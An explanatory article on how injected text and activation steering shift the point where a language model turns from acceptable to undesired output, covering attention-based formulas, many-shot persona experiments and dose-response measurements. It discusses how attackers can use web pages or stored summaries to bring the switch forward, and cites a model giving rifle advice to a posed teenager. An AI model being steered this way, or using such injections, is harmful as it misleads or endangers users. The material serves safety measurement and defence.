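# How injected context changes the point at which a language model switches to undesired output

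## What a switch into undesired output is, and what can be injected

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by continuing the text it receives. Sometimes its output is acceptable at first and then turns false, harmful or otherwise undesired. This change happens at the switching point. Adding text to the model's input can bring the switch forward, delay it or prevent it, and so can directly changing the numbers inside the model while it runs.

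In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), George Washington University physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Huo asked GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm. The same question could get a good or bad answer depending on what they had already asked about the shape of the Earth, even though that has no bearing on whether, for example, vaccines are safe.

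GPT-2 is much simpler than a current chatbot, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), no training on human feedback and no safety filter. Johnson and Huo chose it partly because it is small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. Their sample conversations show that the effect occurs in such a model, but not how often.

### How a model produces its next word

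Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one and appends it to the text. The entire computation then repeats on the longer text, so each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one (Huo and Johnson, 2026, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*). The whole input at a given step is the context, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in.

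The model processes text through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2. At each token position it keeps a vector, which in GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer adds another vector to the one it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token.

Attention is the operation that carries information from one position to another. For the current position, the model takes a dot product with each position up to and including that one: it multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, which gives a large number when the vectors point the same way. It then converts these scores s into weights by the rule

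weight of position j = exp(s_j) / sum of exp(s_k) over all available positions k.

If two positions score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the current position receives a mixture of the two in those proportions. Because the weights always sum to one, any text someone adds to the context takes its share from the text already there. This is the basic reason an exchange that looks irrelevant can matter.

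The last step, picking a token, may involve chance, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Near zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), while at higher values it sometimes picks less likely tokens. At a low temperature, the same context gives nearly the same reply on every run. Johnson and Huo kept the temperature low, so when GPT-2's answer about vaccines changed, the changed context was the obvious explanation. Huo and Johnson also observed switches under greedy decoding, so random sampling can't be the general cause of switches.

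Much of the research measures switches in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other. If undesired output has log-odds of −4, its probability is about 2%; at −2 it is 12%, and at 0 it is 50%. The same two-unit increase therefore adds 10 percentage points when it starts from −4 and 38 when it starts from −2. Some switches that look abrupt in probability are steady changes in log-odds.

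### Which output counts as undesired

Johnson and Huo sort output into classes by the idea it conveys. In the Earth example, A is neutral content, such as the question itself; B is desired output, such as "Round" or "It is not flat"; D is undesired output, such as "Flat"; and C is anything else. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), which first stated the idea, used G for good and B for bad. Johnson and Huo labelled the conversations by hand, and Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude assigned the same sequences of letters.

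For a question about the Earth's shape, the undesired answer is easy to identify because it is false. For other questions, an accurate answer can be undesired. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, cite a case in which researchers posed as a teenage user and got long-range rifle advice from DeepSeek-V3 after naming a political target. Similar advice might be acceptable on a website for competitive shooters. Someone therefore has to define undesired output for each application, and Johnson and Huo suggest using documents to do so. For a medical assistant, B could come from clinical guidelines and D from documented misdiagnoses. For a financial assistant, B could come from compliance-approved documents and D from recorded cases of mis-selling.

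B and D can also be represented as vectors. Johnson and Huo run six short phrases for each class (one is "Earth is round") through the model and average each class's vectors from the second-to-last layer. This gives two points in the space of the model's internal states. Taking the dot product of the current context's vector with each point shows which one the context is closer to, in the sense that matters for attention.

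The undesired class can be very broad. Huo and Johnson include harmful, misleading or incorrect content, but also content that is merely repetitive or off-topic. When a small model like GPT-2 "switches", it may have started giving dangerous advice or got stuck repeating a sentence. Readers can infer little about danger from a count that pools the two unless they know how the undesired class was defined.

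### Three quantities that go by the name "tipping point"

Researchers use "tipping point", "crossover point" and similar terms for amounts of quite different things.

One measure of when a model switches is Johnson and Huo's **n\***, the number of desired units the model produces before its first undesired one. If the sequence is ABBBD, where B is desired and D is undesired, n\* is 3. Asked "Is the Earth flat?", GPT-2 went straight to undesired output, so n\* was 0. Asked "Are vaccines dangerous?", it began with safe content and switched later. If the model never switches, n\* is infinite. The units can be tokens or whole sentences, and values in the two units are not interchangeable. Johnson and Huo calculate n\* from dot products among the vectors for the context, B and D.

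**N\***, with a capital N, is the number of worked question-and-answer examples, or shots, at which the log-odds of a model giving an answer that fits a particular persona reach zero. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each shot placed in the model's context asked whether a given statement was something the model would say, and gave the yes or no answer that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one. The more shots the context held, the more likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. N\* is calculated from a curve fitted to the model's answers.

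n\* counts the model's own output after a fixed prompt, while N\* counts text that somebody else supplies, and the model only answers yes or no. At N\*, undesired answers are already as common as desired ones. A developer who can accept one undesired answer in a thousand needs log-odds below about −6.9. If shots keep raising the log-odds, they will pass that limit well before the context reaches N\*.

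The remaining quantity, **steering strength** (m), is the multiple of a chosen vector added to the model's residual stream. The switching point is the value of m at which the undesired output takes over. A LessWrong post, *I found catastrophe geometry in GPT-2's residual stream*, gives a clear example of such a threshold, though it concerns digits rather than harmful output. The experiment added a vector at GPT-2's third layer and tracked the total probability that the next token was a digit. A strength of 20 lowered that probability only from 0.883 to 0.878, but a strength of 30 lowered it to 0.001. The gap between the raw scores also began to change about 70 times faster between strengths of 20 and 25, so the conversion from scores to probabilities does not explain the drop.

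The effect of a given m depends on the length of the vector, the layer and the model, so values of m cannot be compared directly between studies. Bigelow and colleagues got their main results with strengths between −3 and 3, but their interventions were not necessarily weaker than one with a strength of 20.

### What can be added, and by whom

Injected context is any text in the model's input beyond the question itself. Three parties can supply it:

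- The developer of an application can write standing instructions that precede every conversation, and can insert reminders or examples later on.
- The user can add earlier questions, pasted passages or a long series of invented exchanges like the ones in the persona experiments.
- The author of a web page, an email or a file can put text in front of a model that reads the document for someone else. This person needs no account and no contact with the user.

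All injected content reaches the model as tokens in one context. Chat models do receive markers that separate the developer's text from the user's, and training can teach a model to treat the two differently. But Johnson and Huo's attention account has no term for who wrote a passage. In that account, a passage's effect depends on the direction of its vector. Content that points towards D brings the switch forward, and content that points away from D delays it. An attacker can therefore use injected content to cause an earlier switch, and a developer can use it to keep the model's output acceptable for longer.

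Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal state. If v is the vector in the residual stream at some layer, steering replaces it with

v + m·d,

where d is the steering vector and m its strength. A negative m pushes the other way. One common recipe for d needs two contrasting sets of prompts, for example harmful and harmless ones. The experimenter records the activations at the last token of every prompt, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. Johnson and Huo's comparison of D with B rests on much the same arithmetic. They use the difference between two averages to read which way the model is heading, while steering adds such a difference to move it.

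Only someone who controls the running model can do this, which means the company that hosts it or, for an open model, anyone who has downloaded the parameters. Users of a hosted chatbot and people who write web pages can only add text. The owner of a phone that runs its own model has access to both the conversation and the parameters. Johnson and Huo have a more mundane worry about such devices, which is that nobody filters the output and nobody can patch the model from outside.

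Text in the context and activation steering may act on the same quantity. Bigelow and colleagues model both as shifts in the log-odds of a behaviour, so steering can replace some of the examples in the context or cancel their effect.

### Within one reply and across a conversation

A switch can happen in the middle of a reply, when the prompt is fixed and the only new context is what the model has just written. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, point out that such a switch is easy to miss because the early part of the reply can be fluent and correct. A reader who checks only the opening sentences will miss it, and so will an automated system that does the same before acting on the reply.

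In a conversation, the user also adds text at every turn. This happens in the GPT-2 demonstration with the Earth's shape and in the DeepSeek-V3 case, where the rifle advice came over four user messages. Each addition changes the context, so the forecast has to change too, and in the *Fusion-fission* paper Johnson and Huo recompute n\* at every turn. A filter that judges each message on its own has a harder task here than with a single reply. It would classify the exchange about the Earth as harmless, and it might do the same with the question about vaccines.

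A switch can be temporary. Huo and Johnson describe sequences that settle permanently into D and others that cycle, such as BBDDBBDD. The *Fusion-fission* paper includes GPT-2 conversations that move from undesired output back to desired. The first undesired sentence determines n\*, regardless of what the model writes afterwards.

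## Measuring how much injected text it takes

Experimenters can measure the effect of injected text the way pharmacologists measure a drug's strength, who give several groups different doses and record what share of each group responds. For each pair of runs, the experimenter starts the model twice from the same text and injects a passage of a chosen length at a chosen step in only one run. Plotting the share of pairs whose two runs end differently against the number of injected tokens gives a dose-response curve. The number of tokens at which half the pairs end differently is the half-effect dose, or ED50.

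Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, applied this method to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model received a short text with an instruction to continue it naturally. A program added each continuation, about 600 characters long, to the text and sent the result back to the model, repeating this for 30 steps per run. In the treated runs, the program replaced the model's output at step 15 with the injected passage. The main experiment had 200 runs at each of eight doses between 20 and 400 tokens. The temperature was 0.8, high enough for two runs from the same text to diverge by chance.

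The injected passages came from late steps of other runs, which used the same loop but started from a different kind of prompt. Kaplanski calls the passages adversarial, but they contain no attack. They are text that gpt-4o-mini might have written itself if it had started from that kind of prompt.

To compare end states, Kaplanski used an embedding model to turn the last 4,000 characters of each run into a vector, then used an algorithm to sort the vectors into 12 clusters. A pair counted as ending differently if its two runs landed in different clusters. The clusters differ mainly in style, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial, and none represents false or harmful output. The doses below therefore indicate how much text it takes to change the kind of text a model writes, not how much it takes to make a model dangerous.

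### The half-effect dose and the stochastic floor

These are the results of the main experiment:

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Jumped and stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 | 3.5% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 160 | 60.5% | 25.8 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 300 | 65.5% | 30.8 | 14.0% |
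| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

Raw switching is the share of treated runs that end in a different cluster from their paired run. It passes 50% somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. To get a more exact figure, Kaplanski fitted the curve

S(D) = d + (a − d) / (1 + (c/D)^b),

where S is the switching rate at dose D, d is the level the curve starts from, a is the level it approaches at high doses, b sets the steepness and c is the dose halfway between the two levels. The fit gave d = 0.28, a = 0.69, b = 1.16 and c = 36 tokens. Kaplanski reports 36 as the half-effect dose, but halfway between 28% and 69% is 48.5%. The fitted curve reaches 50% at about 41 tokens. A second statistical model also gave 41, and resampling the data gave a median of 52, so "about 40 tokens", or roughly two sentences, is a fair summary.

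The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% resampling interval of 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the starting texts came from only five families and these responded very differently. In a smaller experiment with ten runs per family at each dose, the switching rate for philosophical prompts rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200, then fell to 50% at 400. The rate for reflective prompts barely changed, from 30% to 40%. More runs from the same five families would not narrow the interval much.

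A larger problem is that runs also separate without any injection. Kaplanski compared untreated runs that shared a starting text and found that 34.7% of pairs ended in different clusters, a rate called the stochastic floor. Net switching is raw switching minus this floor. At 400 tokens, it is 67% minus 35%, or 32 percentage points. A net effect of 50 points would require raw switching of 85%, but the fitted curve levels off at 69%. There is therefore no half-effect dose for net switching in the tested range, although the half-effect dose based on raw switching was 40 tokens.

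Net switching is a difference between two rates, not the probability that an injection changes a run, but that probability can be roughly estimated. Of every 100 pairs, about 65 would have matched without the injection. If the injection never brought a diverging pair back together, it separated 32 of those 65, or about half. That is a considerable effect for 400 tokens in a context of about 3,000, but 400 tokens is ten times the dose one would infer from the raw curve.

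The floor also depends on the set-up. In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, passages from other runs produced 54% switching, an off-topic encyclopaedia-style paragraph 24% and random English words 18%. The contrast shows that content matters and that length alone explains little. But the two irrelevant texts came in below the 35% floor, which Kaplanski measured in the later experiment, so a floor from one experiment may be wrong for another even when the loop is the same. (The pilot's tables list untreated runs at 0%. That figure can't be the floor either, since independent untreated runs do diverge.)

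When gpt-4o-mini played both a curious user and a helpful assistant in a conversation, five tokens of off-topic text produced a raw switching rate of 62%, and larger doses did not increase it consistently. The rate was 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400. There is no dose-response curve to fit, and the 35% floor from the continuation loop doesn't apply. Injecting 80 off-topic tokens switched 78% of conversations at step 15 but 52% at step 25, whereas in the continuation loop an injection of 200 tokens had about the same effect at steps 5, 15 and 25.

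Kaplanski repeated part of this work on gpt-4.1-nano, a smaller OpenAI model. Passages from other runs again caused more switching than random words, 38% against 18%. The results for the half-effect dose, the floor and persistence come only from gpt-4o-mini.

### Whether the change lasts

Raw switching looks only at the end of a run. A treated run can jump to a new cluster, return to its old one and still count as switched because its paired run wandered off. To find changes that last, Kaplanski checked each treated run at three points: just before the injection (step 14), at the injection (step 15) and at the end (step 29). A run has jumped if its cluster changes between steps 14 and 15. Two measures of persistence build on this:

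- **Retained escape**: the run jumped, and it ends outside its original cluster.
- **Destination persistence**: the run jumped, and it ends in the same cluster it jumped to.

A run that goes from cluster 3 to cluster 7 and ends in cluster 9 counts for the first measure only. If it ends in cluster 3, it counts for neither.

In the main experiment, the loop kept only the most recent 12,000 characters of its text. With 400 tokens injected, 69 of the 200 runs (34.5%) jumped to another cluster. Of these, 32 ended in the cluster they had jumped to, 13 went back and 24 went elsewhere. Destination persistence, the share of all runs that ended in the cluster they had jumped to, was therefore 16%. Kaplanski puts retained escape, the share that jumped and did not go back, at about 36%, but that is more than the share that jumped at all. The breakdown gives 56 of 200, or 28%. Both measures are well below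 50%, so the half-effect dose for lasting change, if this loop has one, is above 400 tokens.

Kaplanski then ran the loop with its full history, 200 times at each dose up to 400 tokens and 100 times at each higher dose.

| Loop and dose | Jumped | Retained escape | Destination persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped, 400 tokens | 34.5% | 28% | 16% |
| Full history, 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| Full history, 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
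| Full history, 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| Full history, 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| Full history, 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

With full history, the half-effect dose is about 400 tokens for retained escape and about 1,500 for destination persistence. The second figure is uncertain because the interval around the 51% rate runs from 41% to 61%, and the rate falls again at higher doses. For the same model in much the same loop, the half-effect dose was therefore 40, 400 or 1,500 tokens, or none was found, depending on the measure and the memory condition.

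Kaplanski attributes the difference between the two loops to forgetting. In this account, the injected text drops out of the clipped loop's context within 10 to 15 steps, and the run returns to its earlier course. The reported numbers don't fit this well. At 600 characters per step, it takes 20 steps to fill the 12,000-character context, and only 14 steps follow the injection, so a passage of 400 tokens (about 1,600 characters) should still be there at the end. The gap between the loops is also already present at step 15, before clipping has removed anything. Runs that jumped ended up almost the same in both loops. With clipping, 46% stayed in the new cluster and 81% ended outside the old one, compared with 43% and 78% without clipping. A different set of clusters in each experiment could produce such a gap in the jump rates. Forgetting probably matters once clipping removes an injection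 entirely, but these runs don't establish that, and there are no clipped runs above 400 tokens to compare.

The jump rates at high doses also need careful interpretation. An injection of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long, more than the 4,000 that determine a run's cluster. At step 15 the embedding is therefore based only on injected text, and a jump is close to automatic. This also affects destination persistence, which compares the injected text with what the model wrote later. When Kaplanski recorded the destination three steps later, the dip at 2,000 tokens shrank by about half. Extending the runs to 80 steps reduced it further, and destination persistence was 53%, 46% and 46% for the three highest doses. The dip looks like a measurement artifact. Retained escape is the safer measure, although Kaplanski added it after seeing the dip.

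The measured rate of destination persistence depends on how the text is sorted. In the clipped loop at 400 tokens, it was 10% with four clusters and 39.5% with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Sorting only the latest continuation, instead of the last 4,000 characters, gave 27%. With full history, sorting only the latest continuation gave rates at or below 36% at every dose.

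Which measure a developer should use depends on the harm. If the model can send an email or delete a file, even a change that lasts for a single step matters, because one bad step is enough to cause harm. For a long-running assistant that someone might steer away from its task, retained escape is more relevant.

### A change in the model or in its stored text

Some programs ask the model for a summary or a new draft at each step and store only that, instead of keeping a transcript. Kaplanski tested two such loops, one that paraphrased its text and one that summarised it in a sentence and stated the opposite. Both seemed extremely fragile, with raw switching rates of 90% or more at 80 injected tokens. But in these loops, an injection that replaces the model's output becomes the entire stored text. The next step then starts from the injected passage alone, so the output can switch even if the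 injection didn't influence the model.

Kaplanski separated the two effects by comparing this overwrite test with an insert test. In the insert test, the program places the injected passage before the context for one step, then removes the passage and stores what the model wrote. Any lasting change must therefore have come through the model's output. Each figure below comes from 50 runs of gpt-4o-mini.

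| Loop | Injected tokens | Overwrite | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, keeps its history | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, keeps its history | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, keeps latest output | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, keeps latest output | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, keeps latest output | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, keeps latest output | 200 | 92% | 12% |

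Most of the apparent fragility disappears in the insert test. In the loops that store only the latest output, the rates for overwriting and inserting differ by 60 to 80 percentage points, and a longer inserted passage had no more effect than a short one. The difference is smaller in the continuation loop, because overwriting there only adds the passage to the existing history. That loop's insert rates of 36% and 40% are also close to the 35% floor, so one exposure to the passage may have had little effect beyond chance.

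The high overwrite rates still matter for security. If an assistant reads an attacker's web page and a sentence from it ends up in the summary that replaces the conversation, the attacker has written part of the assistant's memory. Training the model to resist persuasion won't fix this, so the developer has to control what the program stores.

### Counting outcomes or reading probabilities

Kaplanski's experiments count how sampled runs ended. This is the natural approach when the outcome is a long text, but it works badly when the undesired output is rare. Suppose an injection raises the log-odds of an undesired answer from −9 to −7. The answer becomes about seven times as likely, with its probability rising from about 0.012% to 0.091%. With 200 runs per condition, the expected number of undesired answers is 0.02 without the injection and 0.18 with it. About four times in five, the experimenter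 will see none in either condition and could easily conclude that the injection has no effect.

Log-probability scoring avoids this. The experimenter places a fixed undesired answer after the context, reads the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens and adds up the logarithms. Subtracting the same sum for a desired answer gives the log-odds. Each answer needs only one pass through the model. The experimenter samples no reply, so there is no stochastic floor to subtract, and a shift from −9 to −7 is as easy to detect as a shift from −1 to 1. Measurements at low doses can therefore help locate a switching point at a higher dose, as long as the log-odds follow a known curve, such as the power law in the number of shots that Bigelow and colleagues fitted.

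Different prompts still give different scores, and pairing reduces this source of noise. If A is the score with the injection and B the score without it, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the difference varies less when prompts that score high in one condition also score high in the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example with next-token probabilities in which pairing lowers the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice, since it adds statistical power without any new data. Both works compare two models on the same questions, but the algebra is the same for one model with and without an injection.

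Log-probability scoring requires someone to write down the undesired answer in advance. This is easy for a yes-or-no question, but harmful advice can take countless forms, and an injection may make one wording less likely while making harmful advice as a whole more likely. Some outcomes aren't a piece of text at all. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose combination of tool calls deletes important data. To detect this, the experimenter has to run the agent and check the whole run. Sampled text also needs a classifier, and classifiers make errors, for example on negated sentences. A company that hosts a model may not reveal its token probabilities. Kaplanski did not store token probabilities, and suggests measuring future doses by how improbable the injected text is under the model instead of by its length.

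Several methods are designed to estimate the probability of rare outcomes without enormous samples. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is infeasible for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. Even at 10^-5, an outcome is expected only once in 100,000 samples. For small transformers, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that fits a distribution to the model's raw scores in ordinary cases and extrapolates to rare ones. Its estimates could be checked against brute-force sampling, but that check is infeasible for a large model.

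Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep sampling from the original model. At intervals, they use the model's internal state to identify which partly written outputs seem closer to the rare event, and shift more of the sampling towards those. Their method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks with both small and large models. A similar method could suit long replies, where there is no fixed answer to score but some openings are clearly more likely than others to lead to the rare event.

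### Runs that end before a switch

Every run in Kaplanski's loops lasted 30 steps, but replies and conversations usually vary in length, and many end before any undesired output appears. When that happens, n\*, the number of desired units before the first undesired one, is unknown. If a program cuts a reply off after 12 acceptable sentences, the experimenter knows only that n\* is at least 12. Statisticians call this a right-censored observation. Leaving these runs out makes switches look earlier and more common than they are, because only the runs that switched remain. Recording them as safe makes the model look better than the evidence allows.

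Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a trial early, uses each run for as long as it lasts. For every step u, the analyst calculates the hazard h(u), the share of runs still going that switch at that step. The probability of getting past step t without a switch is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 10 switch at the first step, 40 then stop without switching, and 10 of the remaining 50 switch at the second step. The hazards are 0.1 and 0.2, so the estimated probability of no switch within two steps, S(2), is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the estimated risk of a switch is 28%. Counting the 40 stopped runs as safe would lower that estimate to 20%.

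The calculation assumes that runs that stopped would have been as likely to switch later as runs that continued. This is usually true of runs cut off by a fixed token limit, but not of refusals, because a model that refuses has ended the reply for a reason closely related to its risk of switching. How to treat replies that the model finished by itself depends on what is being estimated. A finished reply can count as safe in an estimate of how many replies contain undesired output, but in an estimate of the risk per sentence, it supplies information only up to its last sentence.

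Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied this approach to conversations with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation began with a question the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages that pressed it to change its answer, for example by claiming expertise or appealing to emotion. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations still correct after eight rounds were censored. An abrupt change in content from one user message to the next sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer. A large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk, which Li and colleagues interpret as adaptation. Alternatively, the conversations that lasted through many changes may have been more resistant from the start.

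The same reasoning applies when an experimenter samples one prompt repeatedly and waits for an unsafe reply. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) point out that if one reply in a million is unsafe, ten samples will almost never include one. They treat a prompt with no unsafe reply as censored at the number of samples taken. They use these data to calculate a lower bound on how many replies a new prompt will produce before the first unsafe one, calibrated so that the bound holds for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. They tested the method with Llama 3.2 on prompts from a toxicity dataset. The guarantee requires the experimenter to set the number of samples for each prompt before seeing any replies, so it no longer applies if they keep sampling because the last few replies looked suspicious.

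## The formula based on competition for attention

The methods in the previous section can locate a switching point only after observing many runs. Johnson and Huo try to calculate it in advance, using only the vectors for the prompt and the two kinds of output. Their derivation starts from a single attention head, the unit that carries out the attention operation. GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and the formula replaces all 144 with one.

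### One attention head, step by step

The simplified head works with whole units of meaning and has one fixed vector each for neutral content (A), desired output (B) and undesired output (D). It produces each new unit in two steps:

1. It applies attention from the last unit to the whole context, including the last unit itself. The resulting weighted sum of the units' vectors is the context vector c.
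2. It compares c·B with c·D. The class with the larger dot product is the next output.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). These vectors don't come from a trained model. They have two dimensions so that readers can draw them, but the algebra is the same for GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

If the context is just A, all the attention goes to A, and c = A. Since A·B is 0.32 and A·D is 0.21, the first output is B.

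The context is now AB, and the last unit is B. Its dot products are 0.32 with A and 0.64 with itself, which give weights of 0.42 and 0.58. The context vector is therefore 0.42A + 0.58B. Its dot product with D (0.50546) is slightly larger than its dot product with B (0.50539), so the output switches to D after one desired unit.

The head switched because it had produced desired output. Adding B to the context moved c towards B, and B has a larger dot product with D (0.72) than with itself (0.64). This is possible because a dot product depends on length as well as direction, and D is longer than B. D's component along B has length 0.9, while B has length 0.8. If B and D had equal lengths, B·D could never exceed B·B, and this model would never switch after a run of desired output.

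### The formula and its three regimes

Suppose the conversation so far consists of units P_1, P_2 and so on, and the head has since produced n desired units. The last unit is B, so a unit P_i gets attention in proportion to exp(P_i·B / T), and each B gets attention in proportion to exp(B·B / T). The lead of desired over undesired output is

c·B − c·D = (1/Z) × [Σ (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B / T) − n (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)],

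where Z is the sum that makes the weights add up to one. Z is always positive, so it affects the size of the lead but not its sign. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for n gives the formula:

n\* = [Σ (P_i·B − P_i·D) exp(P_i·B / T)] / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)],

rounded up to a whole number.

- **P_i·B − P_i·D** is how strongly a unit of the conversation favours desired over undesired output.
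- **exp(P_i·B / T)** is the attention that unit gets, before normalisation, once the head is producing desired output.
- **The numerator** adds these up, giving the lead that desired output starts with.
- **The denominator** is the amount of that lead that each new desired unit uses up.
- **T** is an effective temperature that controls how sharply attention favours the largest dot products. It comes from the scaling built into attention, which makes it 8 in GPT-2, and has nothing to do with the temperature used to sample tokens.

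For a prompt that consists only of A, the signs of two differences determine what happens:

| Regime | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate switch | A·D > A·B | ADDD…, n\* = 0 |
| Delayed switch | A·B > A·D and B·D > B·B | AB…BDDD…, n\* finite |
| No switch | A·B > A·D and B·B > B·D | ABBB…, n\* infinite |

Anyone using the formula has to check these signs before dividing. If the numerator and denominator are both negative, the quotient is positive and looks like a delayed switch, but the output is undesired from the start. When A·B and A·D are almost equal, random sampling can determine the outcome.

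In the delayed regime, the switch comes later the more strongly the prompt favours B. Johnson and Huo define Δ_raw as A·D − A·B, which is negative in this regime, so the run of desired output gets longer as Δ_raw becomes more negative. They write that the run gets longer "as Δ_raw increases", which is confusing because an increase would bring Δ_raw closer to zero and make the run shorter.

Johnson and Huo add that for undesired output to continue once it has begun, D·D must exceed B·D. This always holds in the delayed regime. The squared distance between B and D is B·B + D·D − 2B·D and can't be negative, so if B·D is larger than B·B, it must be smaller than D·D. Two outputs in this one-head model therefore can't alternate indefinitely. Johnson and Huo get cycles such as BBDDBBDD only after adding other parts of the transformer.

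A finite n\* matters only if the reply is long enough to reach it. A model with an n\* of 500 sentences will look safe in replies of 20 sentences. Developers can therefore either remove the switch or delay it beyond the longest reply the model can give.

### Injecting content into the conversation

Anything added to the conversation adds a term to the numerator. With the vectors above and T = 1, the denominator is 0.08 × exp(0.64) = 0.152. Dividing each term by this number gives the change in n\*, before rounding, from one added unit:

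| Added unit P | P·B − P·D | exp(P·B) | Change in n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the neutral prompt | 0.11 | 1.38 | +1.00 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | −0.12 | 1.17 | −0.93 |
| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.12 | 0.85 | +0.67 |
| B, desired output | −0.08 | 1.90 | −1.00 |
| D, undesired output | −0.34 | 2.05 | −4.60 |

Johnson and Huo use the conversation ACCA, in which two units of other content (C) separate two neutral units (A). With C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the numerator is 2 × 0.1515 − 2 × 0.1408 = 0.0213. Dividing by 0.1517 gives 0.14, so n\* is 1. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), the numerator is 2 × 0.1515 + 2 × 0.1023 = 0.5075. Dividing by 0.1517 gives 3.34, so n\* is 4. Without the two Cs, n\* would be 2.

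The two versions of C are exact opposites, but the harmful one has the larger effect. It also points partly towards B, so it gets more attention while the model is producing desired output. In this example, each unit an attacker injects has a larger effect than each opposite unit a defender injects.

The row for B shows that, in the delayed regime, each desired unit in the prompt brings the switch forward by exactly one unit, because it uses up the lead just as a desired unit in the reply would. A developer who adds a few examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt would therefore make the switch come sooner. According to the formula, it is better to add content that favours B over D, as the question does here, and this content need not resemble B. In the no-switch regime the sign reverses, and adding B is harmless.

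These results also depend on T. If T is 8 instead of 1, the same vectors give an immediate switch with the first C and an n\* of 6 with the second. The example shows which way injected content can move the switch, but its numbers don't apply to a real model.

The formula also leaves out the order of earlier exchanges, so it gives ACCA and CAAC the same n\*. Johnson and Huo report, however, that this order can affect the answer in GPT-2.

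### Whether politeness matters

In April 2025, Johnson and Huo used an early version of the formula to examine whether people should be polite to chatbots. They concluded that politeness has a negligible effect on whether and when the output switches. "Please" and "thank you" have little to do with the subject of a question, so Johnson and Huo expected the vectors for these words to be nearly orthogonal to both B and D. The two dot products would then be close to zero, as would the term these words add to the numerator.

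Polite words still take some attention away from the rest of the prompt, but this shrinks c·B and c·D by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. In this model, added text therefore moves the switching point only if it also favours one output over the other. At higher sampling temperatures, shrinking both scores does have a small effect, because it makes the probabilities of B and D more equal.

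The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about the vectors, which Johnson and Huo did not measure. Strictly, it requires only that polite words have equal dot products with B and D, but this is also unproven. It is least certain in the later layers, where the vector at the position of "please" already contains information from the words before it and may well point in a direction that matters to the answer.

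In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (August 2025), Johnson and Huo give an example with and without this assumption. They use three dimensions and slightly different vectors for A, B and D, which give an n\* of 3 for the prompt A. In the conversation ACCA, with C orthogonal to the other vectors, n\* is 6, the same as without C. They then describe C as content such as politeness and give it the vector (−0.15, −0.2, 0), in the same plane as the other three. Working through the steps with this vector gives two more neutral units, then 14 desired units and then the switch. Politeness delays the switch in this case, but a vector pointing the other way could bring it forward.

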